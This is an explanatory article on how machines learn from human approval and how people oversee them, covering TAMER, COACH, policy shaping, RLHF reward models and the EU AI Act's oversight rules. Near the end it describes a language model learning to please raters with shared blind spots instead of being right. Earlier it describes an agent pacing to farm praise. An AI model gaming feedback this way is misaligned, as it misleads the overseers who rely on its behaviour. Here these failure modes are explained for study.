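# Machine decisions under human evaluative feedback and oversight

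## What does it mean for a machine to decide and a person to evaluate?

In many workplaces and laboratories, a computer system makes decisions and a person judges them by approving, rejecting or scoring them. A robot learns to move from an operator who praises and scolds it with two buttons. A bank officer reviews the scores that software gives loan applicants. A language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, waits for its user's consent before it sends a payment. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from human feedback, engineers call it supervisory control, and lawyers call it human oversight. All three groups study how a machine can learn from people's judgements and whether those judgements improve the decisions.

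Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of how good a machine's decision was, without any statement of what the right decision would have been. Human oversight is a person's ability to watch a machine's decisions and to stop, change or reverse them. The same person is often both a trainer, whose feedback changes the machine's later decisions, and an overseer, who can stop or change a decision now.

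### A machine that decides expense claims

A company's employees might submit 1,000 expense claims a month. A machine reads each claim and picks one of four responses: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or ask the employee for a missing document. It gets 900 claims right and 100 wrong, judged by what the company's expense rules require once all the facts are known. Nobody knows in advance which 100 are wrong, so a clerk reviews the machine's work. The clerk can raise the number of correct decisions above 900 by fixing wrong ones, but can also lower it by changing right ones.

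Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An estimate that a hotel bill has a 93% chance of meeting the rules is a prediction, and "Pay this" on the clerk's screen is a recommendation. The system decides when it marks the claim as payable, and executes that decision when it sends the bank transfer. A clerk who reads recommendations still makes the decision, at least formally, but one who reads a list of completed transfers can only ask for the money back.

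*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the more exact terms that researchers who build learning machines use for the same scene. The state is the information that bears on the decision: the amount, the receipt and the travel dates. The action is whichever of the four responses the machine picks. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state (it is unrelated to the company's expense rules). The reward is a number that the machine receives after it acts. In a video game, the game supplies the reward as points. An expense office has no built-in score, so the clerk's approvals are an obvious candidate for the reward.

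An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the machine's current policy would achieve on average in the same state. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy from s.

Suppose a hotel bill for €480 arrives without a receipt, and the right response is to ask for one. A right response scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and later claims don't count. If the machine's current policy pays such bills 80% of the time and asks for the receipt 20% of the time, its average score is 0.2. Asking then has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and paying has an advantage of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the machine improves until it asks 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.9 and the advantage of asking shrinks to 0.1, although asking still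 scores 1. The difference between score and advantage matters for training once people praise a machine less for behavior they have come to expect.

### Judging, telling and showing

The clerk could teach the machine about the €480 bill in several ways, and only some of them are evaluations.

| Kind of input | What the clerk provides |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A direction for this kind of case: "ask for a receipt on any hotel bill over €100" |
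| Demonstration | A stack of hotel claims that the clerk has processed by hand, for the machine to imitate |
| Correction | A better response in place of the machine's: "ask for a receipt" instead of "pay in full" |
| Evaluative feedback | A verdict on what the machine did: "wrong", or 2 out of 10 |
| Preference | A choice between two responses that the machine has produced |

The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) separates evaluative feedback, which it also calls critique, from corrective feedback. Correction and demonstration are more alike, since both tell the machine what to do. Under the definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a correction must turn something imperfect the machine has done into something the person prefers, whereas a demonstration doesn't start from the machine's behaviour and researchers generally assume it is optimal.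 *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that demonstrations almost always cover a longer stretch of behaviour, often a whole episode, while a correction covers a few steps. It also has a looser category, descriptive feedback, for remarks about a feature of the behaviour or its outcome ("the missing receipts are the problem").

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* counts preferences as a form of evaluative feedback, while Zhang and colleagues put them in a separate category. The separate category has some merit, because a preference for one response over another doesn't show whether either was good.

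The more responses a machine could have given, the less it learns from a bare verdict of "wrong". If it could only pay or refuse, "wrong" would identify the right answer, and a rejection would be as informative as a correction. With four possible responses, "wrong" leaves three. If the task is to write a letter to the employee, "wrong" rules out one letter among countless others.

Evaluative feedback carries little information, but giving it requires less skill than demonstrating the task. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful comments. Learning from demonstration requires someone who can do the task well, and for some tasks no such person is available. A coach must still be able to recognise a good performance, so the analogy does not apply to tasks where the trainer cannot.

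### One judgement, two jobs

Suppose the clerk rejects the €480 payment. If the payment was waiting for the clerk's consent, the rejection serves as oversight by stopping it. If the company also stores the rejection and later uses it to adjust the machine's policy, the rejection becomes training and changes how the machine treats future hotel bills.

Feedback and oversight do not require each other. A company can let a clerk block any payment even if its software never learns from the clerk. It can also pay every claim immediately and have the clerk score a sample later. Those scores may train the software, but they come too late to stop the payments.

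A judgement can work well as oversight but badly as a training signal. The clerk might block a sound claim because the employee has asked to withdraw it. This is correct oversight, but unless the company also records the reason, it trains the machine to treat sound claims as bad. The clerk might also let a €3 error pass because fixing it would cost more than €3. That is sensible office practice, but the error enters the training data as an example of a right decision. Worse, a company may count every claim that nobody objected to as approved, including those that nobody opened.

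An override, in which the overseer replaces the machine's decision with another, carries more information than a rejection because it shows which decision the overseer wanted. A machine that learns from overrides is learning from corrections, even if the overseer thinks of them as routine checking.

### Before the act, during it and after it

An approval gate is a point at which the machine may not act until a person agrees. It gives the clerk the most control over each decision, but it is slow. At two minutes a claim, 1,000 claims take a little over 33 hours. Interruption takes less of the clerk's time, because the machine works through the monthly payment run on its own and the clerk steps in only to stop it. But if the clerk notices at claim 300 that the machine has been paying duplicate invoices, halting the run does not recover the payments already made.

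A rating or an audit comes after the machine has acted, so it can correct a decision only if the decision is reversible. The company can recover an overpayment from the next salary, but it cannot give back a trip that an employee cancelled because the machine refused an advance. Later judgments are often better, though, because more information is available. By the end of the month, the duplicate invoice has turned up and the hotel has answered its email. This can make a late evaluation more valuable for training, although it may come too late to be useful for oversight.

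People often describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to "the loop". In debates about autonomous weapons, a person *in* the loop must start the weapon's action, and a person *on* the loop can abort an action that the weapon has begun by itself. In the expense office, the clerk at the approval gate is in the loop and the clerk watching the payment run is on it. *Over* the loop is used more loosely, generally for a person who sets limits ("nothing above €2,000 without a signature") and reviews results in bulk without following individual decisions. Machine-learning engineers also say "in the loop" of people who label data while a model is being built, and who may have no power over any live decision, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether someone is an overseer or a trainer.

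*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of authority that can be delegated to agents built on language models, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. It also distinguishes between the party that delegates the task, the operator who approves or takes over, and the people whom the outcome affects. In the expense office these are the company, the clerk and the employee waiting for the money, and their interests can differ. The paper warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The button lets the clerk step in, but the clerk may not notice when to press it, a problem that worried engineers long before machines learned from feedback.

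### Where these ideas come from

In what engineers called supervisory control, a person programs a computer from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process from moment to moment. Thomas Sheridan of MIT, who gave the idea a standard definition, worked on remotely operated robots. Supervisory control suits these robots because the fast adjustments happen at the robot's end, so a communication delay slows the operator's commands but not the adjustments. The machine may work alone while a person checks on it occasionally, or it may complete one instruction, report back and wait for the next.

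In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial process plants, explained why overseeing an automated system is harder than it looks. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet leave him the tasks they could not automate. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has less, because skills fade without use.

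The operator's other task is to monitor. Citing vigilance studies going back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The more serious irony is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, because the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

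Bainbridge's argument was about control rooms, with vigilance experiments behind one part of it, and how well it applies to the expense office depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. With 100 wrong decisions in 1,000, the clerk meets an error about once in every ten claims, which is very different from watching a dial that never moves. The clerk may also know things that the machine does not, or be able to telephone the hotel. But if the machine improves until it gets 999 claims right, the clerk is looking for one error a month, which is much closer to the situation she described. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

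Using a person's approval to train a machine has a separate history. An early and influential example is TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* cites it as a standard case of learning from evaluative feedback. A trainer watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns from those signals without a programmed reward. Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who mostly guarded against failures, the trainer mostly taught the agent how to act.

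More recent writers want the person and the machine to adapt to each other. Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, trace this goal to J. C. R. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" of the 1960s. They define collaborative decision-making as combining human judgement of context with machine analysis through two-way exchange and adaptive coordination. They call it assistance if the person only accepts or rejects the machine's outputs and neither adjusts.

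The clerk who clicks "approve" and "reject" on a machine that never changes does not meet this demanding standard. To meet it, the machine must be trained on those clicks, and the clerk must learn where the machine tends to fail and check there first. Luo and colleagues also divide a decision into stages: choosing which factors count, weighting them, combining the information, and making the final choice. A clerk who sees only verdicts takes part only in the last stage, and may be unable to tell that the machine never used the travel dates. The same review notes that authority and responsibility can be separated when a machine's recommendation in effect determines the outcome and a person nominally approves it.

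### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union has written part of this into law in Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring, law enforcement or access to essential services. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such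 as policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

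## How does a machine learn from approval and disapproval?

The simplest way to train a machine on the clerk's approvals is to count each one as a point of reward and use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which has the machine try actions and adjust its policy to raise its total reward. This method sometimes works. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which a trainer's reactions counted as rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, and the machine learned useful policies as long as the trainer was consistent.

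One problem is that an agent can collect the same point repeatedly. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door and stays silent when it steps back. The robot then earns more praise by pacing back and forth than by going through the door. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues describe a version of this problem in *Policy Shaping*, where they added a simulated teacher's feedback to the points in a small Pac-Man game. When the feedback was rare or unreliable, the agent could end up moving between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came close.

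The trainer meant "that step was good", but the algorithm treated the praise as reward to accumulate. Other methods interpret the same signal differently. TAMER treats it as a rating of the action, and COACH as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. Policy shaping treats it as a possibly mistaken judgement of whether the action was right, and a reward model as evidence of a hidden score.

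### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed that an agent should learn to predict its trainer's feedback and then do whatever it expects the trainer to like most. They write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent has no direct access to H, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ, from the feedback so far, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

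a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

When the trainer gives a signal h, the agent compares it with the prediction. In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of a claim and whether it has a receipt, and each signal changes the weights w:

w ← w + step size × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × features

Suppose Ĥ is 0.6 for paying the €480 hotel bill and 0.1 for asking for the receipt. The machine pays, and the clerk presses the disapproval key, worth −1. The error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. If the step size closes half of that gap, the prediction for paying drops to −0.2. Asking for the receipt now has the higher prediction, so the machine does that next time.

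The example also shows how disapproval leads a TAMER agent to try new actions. Many learning algorithms occasionally act at random to find out what else might work. Knox and Stone found this unnecessary in their tasks, because the agent chooses something else when a good trainer disapproves of its current choice. Random actions would still be needed if the trainer didn't know about some actions or couldn't judge their value.

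A TAMER agent avoids the pacing robot's loop because it does not add up future feedback. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered where an action leads. If paying a doubtful bill now will cause a dispute next month, the clerk's disapproval should reflect that. This removes most of what reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem, or how to tell which earlier actions earned a later reward. A chess program that receives a point only for winning must divide that point among forty moves, whereas an attentive trainer comments on individual moves.

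The comment still arrives a little late. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car rocks between two hills to gain momentum, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next began. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each. If f(x) is the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds, an action that began t₁ seconds ago and ended t₀ seconds ago gets this share of the credit:

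c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁

In Mountain Car, the agent treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from action to feedback as equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window and gets 25%. The two actions before that get 37.5% each. The agent mixes the features of these actions in the same proportions, predicts the feedback for the mixture and uses the error to correct its weights. Some of the credit goes to the wrong action, but over many key presses the action that the trainer cares about should turn up in the window more often than its neighbours.

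Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, so that the agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. They also changed how credit works. Each recent action becomes a training example of its own, with the loss

weight × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where the weight is the probability that the trainer meant that action. They widened the window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the signal. The agent also stores these examples and trains on them repeatedly, which gets more learning out of each key press.

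In Knox and Stone's experiments, agents trained by people learned quickly at first, but automatic methods later matched or surpassed them. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, which nineteen people trained, TAMER agents beat an automatic learner tuned for long-run performance only during the first five episodes. After that, the two were about level, though agents with the five worst trainers finished somewhat behind the automatic learner.

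### COACH: feedback as a comparison with the current policy

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make H change during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found experimentally that the same action can draw praise or criticism depending on how the agent behaved before. They designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for such trainers. It treats the feedback f as an estimate of the action's advantage over the current policy.

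COACH has no model of the trainer and changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move those numbers to make action *a* more likely in state *s*. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives the same formula for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program has to estimate the advantage from rewards, while COACH uses the trainer's number in its place.

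Suppose a machine can either pay or ask. It keeps one preference number for each action, and the probability of asking is e^θ(ask) / (e^θ(ask) + e^θ(pay)). Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a 50% chance. The machine asks, and the clerk gives "+1". The gradient is +0.5 for the preference to ask and −0.5 for the preference to pay. With α = 0.5, the preferences move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of asking rises to about 62%. A second "+1" for asking raises it to about 71%. If the first signal had been "−1", the probability of asking would have fallen from 50% to about 38%.

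A trainer can teach in stages if the machine treats feedback as advantage. Suppose paying the bill in full scores 0, paying part of it scores 0.5 and asking for the receipt scores 1. While the machine always pays in full, paying part is an improvement, with an advantage of +0.5, and the clerk praises it. Once the machine has learned to ask for the receipt, paying part has an advantage of −0.5, and the clerk objects. COACH can follow both signals, whereas TAMER would treat them as contradictory grades for the same action.

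When praise fades, a reward can make a robot trained with TAMER less likely to repeat the rewarded action, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first taught it to stay still in front of a ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large signal. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. Suppose TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 2 for driving. A single reward of 1 is less than 5, so it lowers the prediction for staying, possibly below 2. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

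The TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH learned five behaviours on it in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, though it tended to forget, and failed at the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew how the algorithm worked, so these results don't show how well COACH would learn from a non-expert.

COACH can also use feedback from a trainer who ignores the machine's usual behaviour and simply gives each action a fixed score. In the earlier example, the machine pays such bills 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time. If the trainer gives 1 for asking and 0 for paying, the gap between the machine's two preferences moves towards asking by 0.8 when it asks and doesn't move when it pays, an average of 0.16 per claim. With advantage feedback (+0.8 for asking and −0.2 for paying), the gap moves towards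 asking by 0.64 when it asks and 0.04 when it pays, which also averages 0.16. The two kinds of feedback produce the same average change, but the steps vary less with advantage feedback.

### What the convergence proofs cover

COACH is called "convergent" because MacGlashan and colleagues argued that its policy will reach a local optimum, one that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the action's expected total reward or its advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of a step, a right-or-wrong verdict, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy than it should.

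The cause is discounting. Reinforcement-learning problems usually have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that comes t steps later counts for γ^t of its value. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9, so right is better. COACH leaves out the discount, so with step-by-step reward feedback it values left at 14 and goes left. TAMER counts only the first step's reward, so it goes right even when γ is 0.9 and left is better, at 13.

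Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t counts the steps since the episode began. It also gives every earlier action in the episode a share of each new signal:

θ ← θ + α × γ^t × f × (sum of ∇ log π over the actions so far)

When the feedback is the immediate reward, each action is credited with all the discounted rewards that follow it. On average, this is the same update as in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm whose convergence other researchers had already analysed. When the feedback is the advantage, which measures departures from the policy's own average, the signals for later actions average out to zero, leaving only the signal for the action itself. When the feedback is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that is always right earns the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + ..., so the best policy is the one the trainer wanted.

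These proofs assume that the trainer is consistent. For reward feedback, they guarantee only a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot from which improvement is still possible. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that E-COACH comes close to a fully optimal policy, which reaching a local optimum doesn't guarantee. Shah and colleagues also state that the original COACH ends up with a poor policy under right-or-wrong feedback, but they work through an example only for reward feedback. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages, although Shah and colleagues note that it could handle advantages in other experiments.

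Convergence also doesn't guarantee fast learning. A policy may converge to its optimum only after a million key presses, which is more than any clerk will give.

### Policy shaping: feedback as an unreliable label

Griffith and colleagues' method allows for mistakes explicitly. It assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that each label comes out correct only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. If an action is right, the trainer approves it with probability C, and if it is wrong, with probability 1 − C. After p approvals and q disapprovals, the evidence that the action is right is C^p × (1 − C)^q, and the evidence that it is wrong is (1 − C)^p × C^q. Most of this cancels, and only the difference d = p − q matters:

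P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With three more approvals than disapprovals and C = 0.8, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. With a less consistent trainer, at C = 0.6, the same difference gives about 77%. At C = 0.5 the labels are random, and the probability stays at 50% regardless of how many there are. Ten approvals and seven disapprovals give the same probability as three approvals and no disapprovals.

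That formula considers each action separately. If exactly one action is right, a verdict on one of them also carries information about the rest, and Griffith and colleagues give a second formula for this case:

P(action is right) ∝ C^d × (1 − C)^D

where D is the total of approvals minus disapprovals over all the other actions. Suppose the clerk, with C = 0.8, marks "pay in full" as wrong once. Its probability falls from 25% to about 8%, and each of the three other responses rises to about 31%. A single "right" for asking would lift it from 25% to 57%. With four responses, an approval therefore shifts the machine's choices much more than a disapproval does.

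Policy shaping combines human feedback with what the agent learns from the task's own reward, such as game points. Each source gives an estimate of how likely each action is to be the best one. The agent multiplies the two estimates for each action and rescales the products to add up to 100%. If its experience gives asking 30% and paying 70%, while the clerk's labels give them 80% and 20%, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, and asking ends up at 63%. Neither source needs a hand-set weight, because the more certain source automatically has more influence.

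Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, which let them set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct. They compared it with three methods that turn feedback into points or a bonus for the approved action. With constant, perfect feedback, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 matches an agent without a teacher. The best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher gave feedback half the time and was correct 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09, but lower in Pac-Man, with 0.13 against 0.25. The other methods depended on settings that suited one game size. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, they barely helped, while policy shaping still helped.

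Policy shaping has one setting, an estimate of C, which the designer can also get wrong. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than it would have without a teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because the agent then becomes certain of an action after one approval.

The original method keeps a separate count for each action in each state, which is impossible when states are camera images or joint angles. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to generalise from one state to another while allowing for wrong labels. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

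### Reward models and language models

A language model may have thousands of possible next words at each step, too many for people to rate individually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect people's judgements of whole responses and use them to train a reward model, a function that predicts how people would judge a response. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model predicts people will rate highly.

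*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the language model on demonstrations of good answers. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They build the reward model by copying the language model and replacing its final layer, which normally chooses words, with one that outputs a single number, r.

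The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the machine drafts two letters to the employee with the missing receipt, and the reward model scores the first 2 and the second 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made by minimising its negative logarithm, called the loss. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first letter and 1.31 if the rater picks the second, so a less probable choice changes the model more. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

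In the last step, the language model writes answers and an algorithm adjusts it to raise

r(answer) − β × log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

where π₀ is the language model before this step and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that the raters saw, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was before and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. A developer can also skip this training, have the model write several answers and send the one that the reward model scores highest.

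The same approach worked in games and simulated robots before it became standard for chatbots. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Christiano's team treated each clip's score as the sum of the scores of its steps. People didn't rate individual steps, but over many comparisons, the kinds of step that kept appearing in the preferred clips received higher scores.

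Companies also fit reward models to binary feedback, which is cheaper because users supply it in passing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how the Meta AI chatbot lets people hold down on a response and add a heart, which the paper calls a Love Reaction. The developers built a set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and labelled a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A reward model learned to predict the label. For this kind of data, the Bradley-Terry comparison reduces to a single score:

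P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

A label of 0 can mean that the user disliked the answer, liked it without bothering to react, or never found the feature. The developers also repeated positive examples until these made up 10% of the data, so the model's output is better for ranking answers than for estimating the chance of getting a heart. During training, they combined this model with a second reward model based on expert raters' comparisons and a third that penalises harmful answers.

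### Sparse, late and wrong feedback

| Method | Sparse feedback | Late feedback | Wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Uses its predictions from similar states | Spreads the signal over a window of recent actions | Moves its prediction the wrong way until later signals correct it |
| COACH | Leaves the policy unchanged | Shifts the signal back by a fixed delay, then shares it with older actions | Changes the policy immediately |
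| Policy shaping | Relies more on the task's own reward | Has no remedy in the original version | Gives each label less weight when C is low |
| Reward model | Predicts judgements for responses that nobody rated | Waits for the finished response, then must infer which part mattered | Averages out random errors |

When feedback is sparse, designers must decide how the machine should interpret silence. TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped. The Love Reaction model counts silence as a 0. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, an algorithm that interprets silence by estimating how often a given trainer praises or criticises. Suppose a clerk objects to 80% of wrong decisions but praises only 20% of right ones, and never does either by mistake. If a decision was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand,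 the clerk's silence makes it 80% likely to be right. If the clerk instead praised often and rarely objected, silence would suggest that the decision was wrong.

Reward models get the most training out of a few human judgements. Zhang and colleagues report that people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments sometimes judged as little as 1% of the agent's actions. The agent then needs a lot of practice, scored by the reward model's predictions. Warnell and colleagues give a figure of around 10 million steps in a simulator, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER. That much practice is practical for a video game or a chatbot but usually not for a physical robot, which cannot run faster than real time.

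Because people give feedback late, the version of COACH on the TurtleBot first assigned each signal to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. It then passed part of the signal to older actions through an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions that fades at every step. For ordinary signals, the trace kept 95% of its strength per step, so an action one second older received about 21% as much credit. For a special "+4" signal it kept 99.99%, so even an action a minute older received about 83%. This let the trainer lead the robot to the cylinder with the ball as a lure and then reward the whole trip at once, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. Measuring the trainer's reaction more directly doesn't remove the delay. Poole and Lee describe a brain response to errors, detectable with electrodes on the scalp, whose peaks come up to half a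 second after the person sees the mistake.

These delays are all short. If the machine pays a fraudulent bill and the clerk finds out a month later, a window of a few seconds is useless, and the office must attach the verdict to the original claim by its reference number. Any of the four methods could then use the verdict. A language model's response raises a different problem because the rater's verdict covers the whole text. If the letter to the employee is polite and clear but names the wrong hotel, a low rating does not show which part was wrong.

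The damage from a single wrong signal depends on the learning method. With the step size from the hotel-bill example, a mistaken "−1" lowers a TAMER prediction from 0.8 to −0.1, which may make the agent switch to a worse action, and it takes three approvals to get back above 0.8. Under policy shaping with C = 0.8, a mistaken disapproval after three approvals lowers the probability that the action is right from 98% to 94%. In COACH, the damage also depends on which action gets the wrong signal. If a machine asks for the receipt 95% of the time, one mistaken "−1" for asking barely changes that. But if the clerk accidentally approves when the machine pays, the chance of paying rises from 5% to 12%.

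Reward models can tolerate many random rating errors. If raters truly prefer one letter nine times out of ten, the fitted gap between the two letters' scores is about 2.2. If a fifth of the raters' clicks go to the wrong letter by accident, the better letter wins 74% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to about 1.0. The ranking stays the same, but the model has a weaker signal to learn from.

Errors that a trainer makes every time are much harder to deal with. If the clerk wrongly believes that the rules allow first-class rail travel, five approvals with C = 0.8 make the machine 99.9% sure that it should pay for a first-class ticket. More feedback makes this worse, because the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If raters share a blind spot, a reward model fitted to their judgments will learn it too, and a language model trained against that reward model can learn to please the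 raters instead of being right. Policy shaping at least also uses the task's own reward, which can counteract the labels. In an expense office, the closest equivalent is an audit by someone other than the clerk.

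## How do experiments collect human feedback, and how do people give it?

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are based on different assumptions about how people give feedback, and testing those assumptions requires experiments with real people. The results depend on who the trainers are, what the experimenters show and tell them, and whether they give feedback through key presses, a slider or facial expressions.

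### Teaching an agent to bowl in 15 minutes

The 2017 test of Deep TAMER used the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves up or down to aim, releases the ball and can then make it spin once. The highest possible score is 270. Warnell and colleagues first had each of nine trainers play two full games to learn the game and measure their own skill. The trainers then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it for 15 minutes in the only session that counted. This session typically produced around 1,000 feedback signals, or about one per second. For comparison, nine trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER.

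All nine Deep TAMER agents at least matched their trainers, and six beat them. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after about 7 minutes, and by the end it had also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the screen images in that time, and neither did two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 points in other work, even after days of training. Warnell and colleagues show Deep TAMER's scores as curves and don't list exact values.

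Nine agents per method are enough to show that Deep TAMER outperforms TAMER. If the two methods were equally good, every Deep TAMER agent would outscore every TAMER agent in only one experiment out of 48,620. The comparison between agents and their trainers is much less certain. If each agent had an even chance of beating its trainer, six or more of the nine would do so about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents that beat their trainers is about 30% to 93%. The trainers had also played only two games, so beating one shows only that an agent can outplay a beginner. The paper gives no significance test for either comparison, and nine people are too few to show how much trainers differ.

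In a smaller comparison, with groups of nine and eight trainers, the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Agents that allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds did better than agents designed for most feedback to arrive within a second. The delay came mainly from judging the result of the throw rather than from slow reactions. Similarly, a clerk who waits for the outcome might praise a careless payment because the bill turned out to be genuine.

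### Who the trainers are and what they know

According to *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers. Designers know how the algorithm will use each signal, so they may train it better than anyone else could. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), an author trained every agent until it found the shortest route through a small grid, and repeated this ten times for each setting. The repetitions show how much one expert's training runs vary, but not how well other people would train the agents.

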